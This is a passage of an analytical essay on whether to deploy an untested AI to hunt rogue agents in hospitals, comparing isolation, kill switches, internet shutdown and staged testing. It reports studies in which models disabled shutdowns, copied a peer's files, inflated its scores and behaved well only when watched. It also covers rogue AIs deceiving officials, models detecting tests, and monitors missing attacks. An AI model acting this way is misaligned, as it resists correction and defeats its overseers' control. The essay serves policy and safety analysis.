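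Who sent the agents affects how risky the new model is, whether it might be related to the attacker, and whether another government will see its deployment as an act of war. The adviser could say that the sender doesn't matter because the hospitals need the agents gone either way. That's true for some remedies, such as a patch, which closes the hole to everyone. If the minister has to act before finding out who sent the agents, the remedy should be one that would be harmless if the guess were wrong.

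### When the two AIs cooperate

The new model's job in the hospitals would be to shut down other AIs, and it might resist. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) describes a study in which seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese developers were given tasks that, if done properly, would lead to another AI being shut down. The models protected the other AI, though nobody had told them to or rewarded them for it. They inflated its test scores, changed settings to prevent the shutdown, behaved well only while someone was monitoring them, or copied the other model's files to another server. In the worst conditions, Gemini 3 Pro disabled the shutdown in 95% of trials and copied the files in 97%.

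Copying rates were highest when Gemini had reason to trust the other AI, and it presumably would have no reason to trust a strange program attacking a hospital. The study also used models that companies have since replaced, and the researchers make no claim about why the models acted as they did. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four leading models as coding assistants and found no confirmed case of sabotage of safety research. However, hundreds of the Hugging Face agents did cooperate with one another.

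A rogue AI might also try to bargain with the new model, offering to share whatever it gained or threatening to do more damage if the new model kept hunting it. The best reason to doubt this would work is that neither AI could enforce the deal. The rogue AI would have every reason to break its promise once it had what it wanted, and a capable new model would expect this.

However, a useful deal could require the hunter to overlook only a few copies, which could then multiply again. From outside, this would look exactly like an honest mistake. The minister can make such a deal harder by using a separate tool, preferably one too simple to have preferences, to count the surviving agents.

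A second AI may be an unreliable inspector of the first, even if the two never collude. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of other models. Every one gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the answers. An inspector that resembles the AI it checks could approve faulty work because they share blind spots.

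### Why the model is hard to withdraw

Ending the deployment gets harder every week, even if the off switch works perfectly. An adviser might overlook this and describe deployment as a trial that the minister can end at any time.

Suppose the new model clears the hospitals, and they come to rely on it over the next few months. Technicians stop maintaining the older tools, some of them leave, and the model takes over jobs that people used to do. If the minister withdrew it now, the chance of a catastrophe might be 60%, compared with 30% on the first night. With the other numbers unchanged, the break-even risk rises from 18% to 43%. A minister who would have refused a model with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe should now keep one with a 40% chance. So even if everyone acts sensibly, the argument that justified switching the model on also justifies leaving it on, and it gets stronger as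 the alternatives get worse.

Problems are also likely to show up late. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before letting its staff use the model more widely as an agent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour appeared only while the company was monitoring that wider use. A hospital might make the equivalent discovery after its old tools were gone.

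Governments have shown some reluctance to give up a useful model. The OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) says that the National Security Agency and other American agencies kept using Mythos in April although the Pentagon had called it a security risk. This account comes from an AI-generated summary. The summary records no actual harm, so the agencies may have been right to keep using the model. But if one part of a government can't get another to stop using a model in peacetime, it would have more trouble doing so during an attack.

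The best counterexample to the claim that a deployed model can't be withdrawn is the Commerce Department's order in June, which took two of Anthropic's strongest models offline. Withdrawal is possible when an official has the power to order it and the public can manage without the model for a while. A minister could protect both conditions by setting an expiry date and paying technicians to keep the old tools working, but that funding would be easy to cut once the emergency was over.

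### Where the argument survives

None of these objections defeats the argument in every case. The argument is strongest when people are behind the attack, because then the crisis isn't evidence against the company's methods. If the company has also deployed five models without trouble, the chance that its next one is dangerous is only about 2.4% by the earlier calculation. If the new model halves the risk from the attack, the total risk is about 17%, compared with 21% using the tested tool. But the new model has to be that much more effective, and the company's good record doesn't show that it is.

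The argument also holds when the remaining tests would teach the minister very little. If the serious faults appear only in real use, as they did with Mythos, three more weeks of laboratory tests may not find them. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that developers should still test models before deployment but rely more on releasing them in stages, monitoring them live and renewing their permission regularly. A minister could accept this and let the model work under close watch, with permission that expires each day unless somebody renews it. This is much more cautious than releasing it into forty hospitals overnight, but it still means deploying the model before the tests are finished.

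Many of the objections are also weaker if the model can't act. A model that studies captured agents on an isolated computer and writes a report that people check could still lie or make mistakes. But it couldn't easily make a deal with the agents in the hospitals, and nobody would come to depend on it to keep the wards open.

In the last case, catastrophe is already very likely. Suppose the risk is 90% without the new model, and the model would halve it. Even with a 43% chance that the model is itself dangerous, deploying it would lower the total risk to about 69%, which is still dreadful. With the same numbers, a model from the company whose AI has just gone rogue becomes worth deploying once the chance of catastrophe without it passes about 60%. The minister would need good grounds for believing the chance is that high, and should get them from someone other than the company.

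## What else could officials do in the time available?

The chance of catastrophe without the new model depends on what officials do instead. The adviser's 30% estimate should account for everything they can do with the means they already have, but she never listed those means. If she assumed technicians would clean one machine at a time while the network stayed connected, her estimate is too high.

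Officials can combine most of the options below. The entries are rough judgements for the hospital case and would differ for a rogue AI that had already spread around the world.

| Option | How soon it works | Likely effect | Damage | Can officials undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate hospital networks | Minutes to hours | Stops spread between hospitals, leaves existing copies | Doctors lose shared records | Yes, by reconnecting |
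| Run services by hand | Hours, if staff have practised | Keeps urgent care going, does nothing to the agents | Cancelled operations, more mistakes | Yes, but not the harm to patients |
| Cut power to a known data centre | Days or longer, if a court must order it | Stops agents that run there | Other customers lose service | Mostly |
| Restrict internet traffic | Hours for a few networks, perhaps never for the world | Slows spread and coordination | Small to enormous, depending on how widely | Partly |
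| Use the strongest tested model | The same night | Finds flaws and drafts fixes | Small, if people check its work | Mostly |
| Let the untested model advise | The same night | May find what the tested model missed | A bad or booby-trapped fix | Mostly, if people try each fix on one machine first |
| Let the untested model act | The same night | Fastest removal, if it works | Unknown | Perhaps not |

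Officials know least on the first night, so that is when it matters most whether they can undo a choice. They can reconnect a hospital the next morning, but they can't undo the theft of a model's files.

### Disconnecting the hospitals

Isolating a hospital means blocking traffic between its network and outside networks, and if possible between its own departments. Technicians can do this crudely by unplugging cables. Agents already inside can still do harm, but they can't spread to other hospitals or receive instructions from outside.

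If officials shut down hospital computer systems, doctors have to work without shared records. Ireland's public health service switched off all its IT systems in May 2021 to limit the damage after criminals encrypted many of its computers. Hospitals went back to pen and paper and cancelled large numbers of appointments. The attackers handed over a decryption key within a week, but the service didn't get all its servers back until September.

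Working by hand can also kill people. Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay estimated in 2023 that when ransomware hit an American hospital, deaths among older patients already admitted rose from about three in 100 to about four. Those hospitals were also dealing with an attack, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of disconnection. But a minister who disconnects forty hospitals should expect some patients to die as a result.

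Disconnection also hinders defenders. A disconnected hospital can't download fixes, and neither a technician in another city nor an AI model in a company's data centre can log in to help. Somebody has to carry files in on a drive or keep one guarded connection open for the repair work.

The best reason to isolate the hospitals is to allow time for tests. In the adviser's example, the chance of catastrophe rose by one percentage point a day, which made three weeks of testing worse than deploying at once. If isolation stops the rise, so the chance stays at 30%, and three weeks of tests catch 90% of dangerous models, the total risk is about 17%, compared with 23.5% for deploying tonight.

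Isolation can help even if it works only partly. If it cuts the rise just to half a point a day, three weeks of testing is slightly safer than deploying at once, but the three-day test from the adviser's example is still the best choice until the rise falls to about a fifth of a point a day. These figures don't count the patients harmed by isolation, whose number grows every day, so the minister can't simply unplug everything and wait.

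### Cutting the agents off from their model

An AI agent consists of a model, which works out what to do, and an ordinary program, which carries out the model's commands. The two can run on different computers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were using models on OpenAI's computers. If the hospital agents' model also runs elsewhere, technicians could wipe hospital machines for weeks without affecting it.

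Cutting the connection would be much quicker. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published guidance along these lines in August 2026, which Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* summarises. Defenders may need to restrict the agent's network access and break its link to the computers that run its model, as well as stopping its own processes. Network records should help technicians find that link, because an agent that depends on a distant model has to keep contacting it. There is no such link to cut if each agent carries a small model with it.

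Once investigators know where the model is running, they can ask whoever owns the computers to switch it off. If the owner refuses, the government might try cutting the electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) treats cutting the power as the last of six steps, after monitoring, cancelling the agent's credentials, shutting down the model, shutting down the building, and forcing network companies to disconnect it.

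They think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify. In their example, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented space. Over several weeks the agent gets into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and feeds the firm false logs. The original developer can't switch the agent off because the licence gave the developer no control over the adapted version.

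Colgan and colleagues conclude that no American official could both quickly and legally cut power to a data centre running a rogue AI. The realistic route is a court order, but getting one could take long enough for the AI to copy itself elsewhere, according to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026). A government might ignore the law in a national catastrophe, but it would still have to deal with backup power, which kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events.

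Officials also have to know which building to cut off. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than the data centres used for training. The hospitals may even keep their records in the same building as the agents' model.

### Shutting down the internet

If the agents are everywhere, officials may consider switching off the internet. Writing for RAND, Vermeer examines three ways to do this and doubts that any would stop a capable rogue AI.

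The large networks that form the internet's backbone could stop announcing which addresses they can reach, leaving most traffic without a route to its destination. But the US government would need to control nearly all those networks at once, and most are probably based abroad.

Officials could instead attack the domain name system, which turns web addresses into the numbers that computers use. This is probably easier, because the system depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States. However, other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. A clever AI could also use the numbers directly.

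The third way is to disconnect the physical equipment. The world has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Large companies have private links that bypass the exchange points, and satellites carry traffic too. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but enough routes would survive for a rogue AI to keep communicating. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to hunt down its copies without using the internet to coordinate.

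Vermeer was looking for measures with effects around the world, so he deliberately left out local ones, such as dividing up networks or cutting power to data centres, which he thinks are probably essential to any overall strategy. A government can, for example, restrict traffic to forty hospitals without interfering with transatlantic cables. The paper therefore doesn't show that only an AI can stop another AI.

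### Do AI kill switches exist?

Officials have some other options, but each works only on computers that somebody already controls. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* explains that powerful AI systems run on many computers at once, so no single switch can shut them off, and companies are building several layers of controls instead.

OpenAI has publicly gone furthest, now requiring staff to pause an agent's activity when the company's monitors raise an alarm about it, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Before this rule, in June, on-call staff let the exercise continue after an alarm. In September, the company told two members of Congress that it was developing automated shutdowns, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026).

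In July, OpenAI needed nine days to find every running version of its research model. It has since introduced a much faster way to stop its models, which OpenAI's *Control Room* describes. Each research job needs authorisation to get output from a model, and the output stops within 35 seconds if someone withdraws that authorisation. It also stops if Control Room breaks down. But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds begin only after someone has decided to act, and that OpenAI hasn't published independent tests of the system.

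Control Room covers OpenAI's research computers, so it couldn't stop a copy running on a hospital's machines. If the minister does use the new model, this is a good reason to keep it on the company's own servers.

Other companies sell switches for use inside one organisation. CrowdStrike launched one in November that ends an agent's activity, stops it from restarting and cuts off its network access. Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, told Cybernews that the hard part is identifying in time which agent to stop (*CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*). Anthropic's results support this view. It ran its monitoring system ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks, and Axios reports that the system missed half of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight every time.

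A switch also doesn't reverse what an agent has already done. If the agent has sent a payment or changed a patient's drug dose, somebody has to find the change and correct it.

More ambitious switches remain proposals. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested in 2024 that advanced chips should work only with a valid licence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wants a cryptographic stop code that a model couldn't break, disable or delete when copying itself, according to ERR's *TI pioneer*. Officials can't get either one during an attack. Jason Rebholz, who runs a security company, told IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* that a universal switch is close to impossible today, and that businesses should control their own agents and keep other people's out.

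### When the AI doesn't want to stop

A capable AI could also persuade people not to use the switches they have, as Christiano argued in the second of his three Toronto lectures in November 2026. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's view that an AI could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government tried to shut the AI down, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the AI, the government or a technology company was causing the trouble.

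In the hospitals, for example, the agents might send managers a fake order to reconnect, or publish a forged memo that blames the government for the outage. Colgan and colleagues make the related point that a capable AI could cause several of their six steps to fail at once by deceiving or threatening the people who would give the orders, so the steps are not six independent chances to stop the system.

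Christiano is mostly worried about systems much stronger than the agents in the hospitals. He sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, an AI able to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Other experts think such systems are much further off. Agents small enough to run on a hospital computer would probably be worse at politics than those systems.

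But the argument doesn't help the adviser much. If a capable AI can talk people out of shutting it down, the new model could too, and it would also have the government's approval and the hospitals' gratitude. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) mentions Christiano's other worry, that people who don't use AI may be at risk when everybody else does. That worry supports using AI in defence, but not using a model before testing is finished.

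He also warns that if a company held back a very powerful system for safety reasons, there is a good chance it would leak or be stolen (quoted in Zvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). But a model awaiting tests sits in one company's data centres, and installing it in forty hospitals would give thieves forty more places to try to steal it.

### Letting the model advise

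Disconnecting the agents doesn't reveal how they got in, so officials would still want the strongest tested model to look for the flaw. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models, so this wouldn't be an unusual choice.

If the tested model fails, the untested one could study the captured agents on isolated computers and send back only text. Engineers would read its proposed fix, try it on a spare machine and then in one hospital, and install it themselves. This would add little delay, because the new model didn't speed up the slowest jobs in the earlier timetable.

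People may not understand what they are installing. An engineer can check a ten-line change that rejects overlong messages, but could miss a way in that a misaligned model had hidden for itself in a 5,000-line replacement for a hospital's login system. Engineers should ask for the smallest fix that works and have the tested model search it for hidden flaws. If nobody can follow the only fix on offer, installing it in effect lets the untested model act on the hospital's machines.

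Acting on advice is also too slow if defenders must remove copies of the rogue AI faster than people can work. A hunter/killer AI might remove them fast enough, but the minister should first check whether isolation has slowed the spread enough that one isn't needed.

### What fits in one day, three days and two weeks

Testers can evaluate the new model while it studies captured agents. Outside evaluators have met similar deadlines. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

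Anthropic's review of Claude Mythos Preview lasted one day. In that time, testers can run existing tests on many computers at once. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks took 700,000 hours of processor time, but 10,000 processors could finish it in about three days and complete a third of it in one day.

A day of testing is enough to find common faults. GPT-6 Astra strayed outside UK AISI's hacking exercises in 12% of runs, so testers with time for only 20 runs would have had a 92% chance of seeing this at least once. With clearer instructions the rate fell to 0.4%. Testers would then have had only an 8% chance of seeing it in 20 runs, and would have needed about 750 runs for a 95% chance. At that rate, a model carrying out 1,000 similar tasks a day across forty hospitals would stray outside its task about four times a day.

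Some tests take more than a day no matter how many computers the testers have. When Astra broke into UK AISI's simulated company network, it typically took about 43 hours, and running more attempts in parallel doesn't make any single attempt faster.

If the model strays outside its task in testing, three days is enough time to rewrite its instructions and see whether it stops. Testers can also read some of its reasoning, which may show why it strayed. They could also build a copy of one hospital's network, run the captured agents inside it and watch what the new model does. Three days probably isn't enough to retrain a faulty model and check that the retraining worked.

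In two weeks, officials can design tests for this particular job, run the model on tasks that last several days, and attack the monitors meant to catch it misbehaving. According to Axios, METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown weaknesses. A two-week attempt would probably have found some of them. But neither period is long enough to show what happens after months of use, when staff have stopped paying attention.

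Extra time for testing helps less if the model can tell when it is being tested. Gibbs reports Christiano's warning that models already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator wants. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time unless it recognises a test. If it recognises half of its tests, it will misbehave in 5% of them, and testers will soon notice. If it recognises all of them, testers will see no misbehaviour however many tests they run.

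Testers can try to make it harder for the model to recognize a test. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic suppressed some of the model's internal activity associated with noticing tests, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. This takes specialist tools and access to the model's inner workings, so the company would have to do it or give outsiders access. Testers can also use real material from the crisis, which they usually lack. A model that reads real hospital records and captured code has less reason to suspect a test than one placed in an invented company.

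### Testing during an Ebola outbreak

Doctors have faced a similar choice between acting and testing. By August 2014 Ebola had killed about 1,000 people in West Africa, and no treatment had proved effective. Two infected American aid workers had received ZMapp, a mixture of three antibodies never tested in a human trial. The World Health Organization asked a panel of experts whether it was ethical to offer such treatments.

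The panel agreed unanimously that it was, under certain conditions. The treatments it was considering had already shown promise in the laboratory and in animals. Doctors had to be open about what they were doing, get informed consent, leave the patient free to refuse, protect confidentiality and dignity, and involve the community. They also had a moral duty to collect and share what they learned, and to evaluate the treatments in the best trials the circumstances allowed.

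ZMapp looked very good at first. Later that month, researchers reported that it had saved all 18 infected monkeys in an experiment. A human trial began in 2015, when the epidemic was already fading. Of the 36 patients who received ZMapp with standard care, 22% died, compared with 37% of the 35 who had standard care alone. This was encouraging, but the trial had too few patients to be sure that ZMapp helped.

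The next large Ebola outbreak began in 2018, in a conflict zone in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. At first, doctors gave experimental treatments case by case. In November, less than four months after the government declared the outbreak, researchers started the PALM trial, and they kept it going even though attackers set fire to treatment centres. Every patient received standard care and one of four drugs, chosen at random. The researchers compared the other three drugs with ZMapp. Sabue Mulangu and colleagues published the results in 2019.

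| Treatment | Deaths within 28 days | Death rate |
|---|---|---|
| ZMapp | 84 of 169 patients | 49.7% |
| Remdesivir, an antiviral drug | 93 of 175 | 53.1% |
| MAb114, a single antibody | 61 of 174 | 35.1% |
| REGN-EB3, a mixture of three antibodies | 52 of 155 | 33.5% |

REGN-EB3 joined the trial late, and 51.3% of the ZMapp patients from the same period died. In August 2019 an independent board recommended that doctors stop assigning patients to ZMapp and remdesivir, because MAb114 and REGN-EB3 were clearly better. If doctors had decided there was no time for a trial and given everyone ZMapp, about 15 more patients in every 100 would have died than with MAb114.

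The adviser could fairly cite this trial to support her view, since two newer drugs with less evidence behind them beat ZMapp, the favourite. The minister shouldn't assume that the older tool is better. But the doctors learned which drugs were better only by comparing them during the emergency, and remdesivir did no better than ZMapp.

Researchers in Guinea found another way to test without refusing anyone help. In 2015, they randomly chose which groups of people around new Ebola cases got an experimental vaccine at once and which got it 21 days later. After the first ten days, nobody vaccinated at once fell ill with Ebola, while 16 people in the delayed groups did. Officials could similarly introduce a new defensive tool in a few randomly chosen hospitals while the others used the best tool already tested.

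But a drug mostly affects the patient who takes it, and an Ebola patient who accepted an unproven drug already had a high chance of dying. A model used in one hospital could get into the computers of a power company in the next town, where nobody has agreed to its use. The panel's condition of informed consent is therefore hard to meet for an AI that acts on live networks, but easier for one that only gives advice, since each hospital can refuse a fix it suggests.

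Unlike a drug, an AI could also detect that it is in a trial and behave better until the trial ends. The patients' results were largely independent, whereas copies of one model in forty hospitals could all fail at the same moment.

Trials of this size are also likely to miss rare disasters. Each group in the PALM trial had about 170 patients. That was enough to tell a 50% death rate from a 35% one, but a group that size has only a 16% chance of including anyone with a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. People testing an AI have an advantage, because they can repeat a dangerous situation 1,000 times on copies of a hospital network that no patients depend on.
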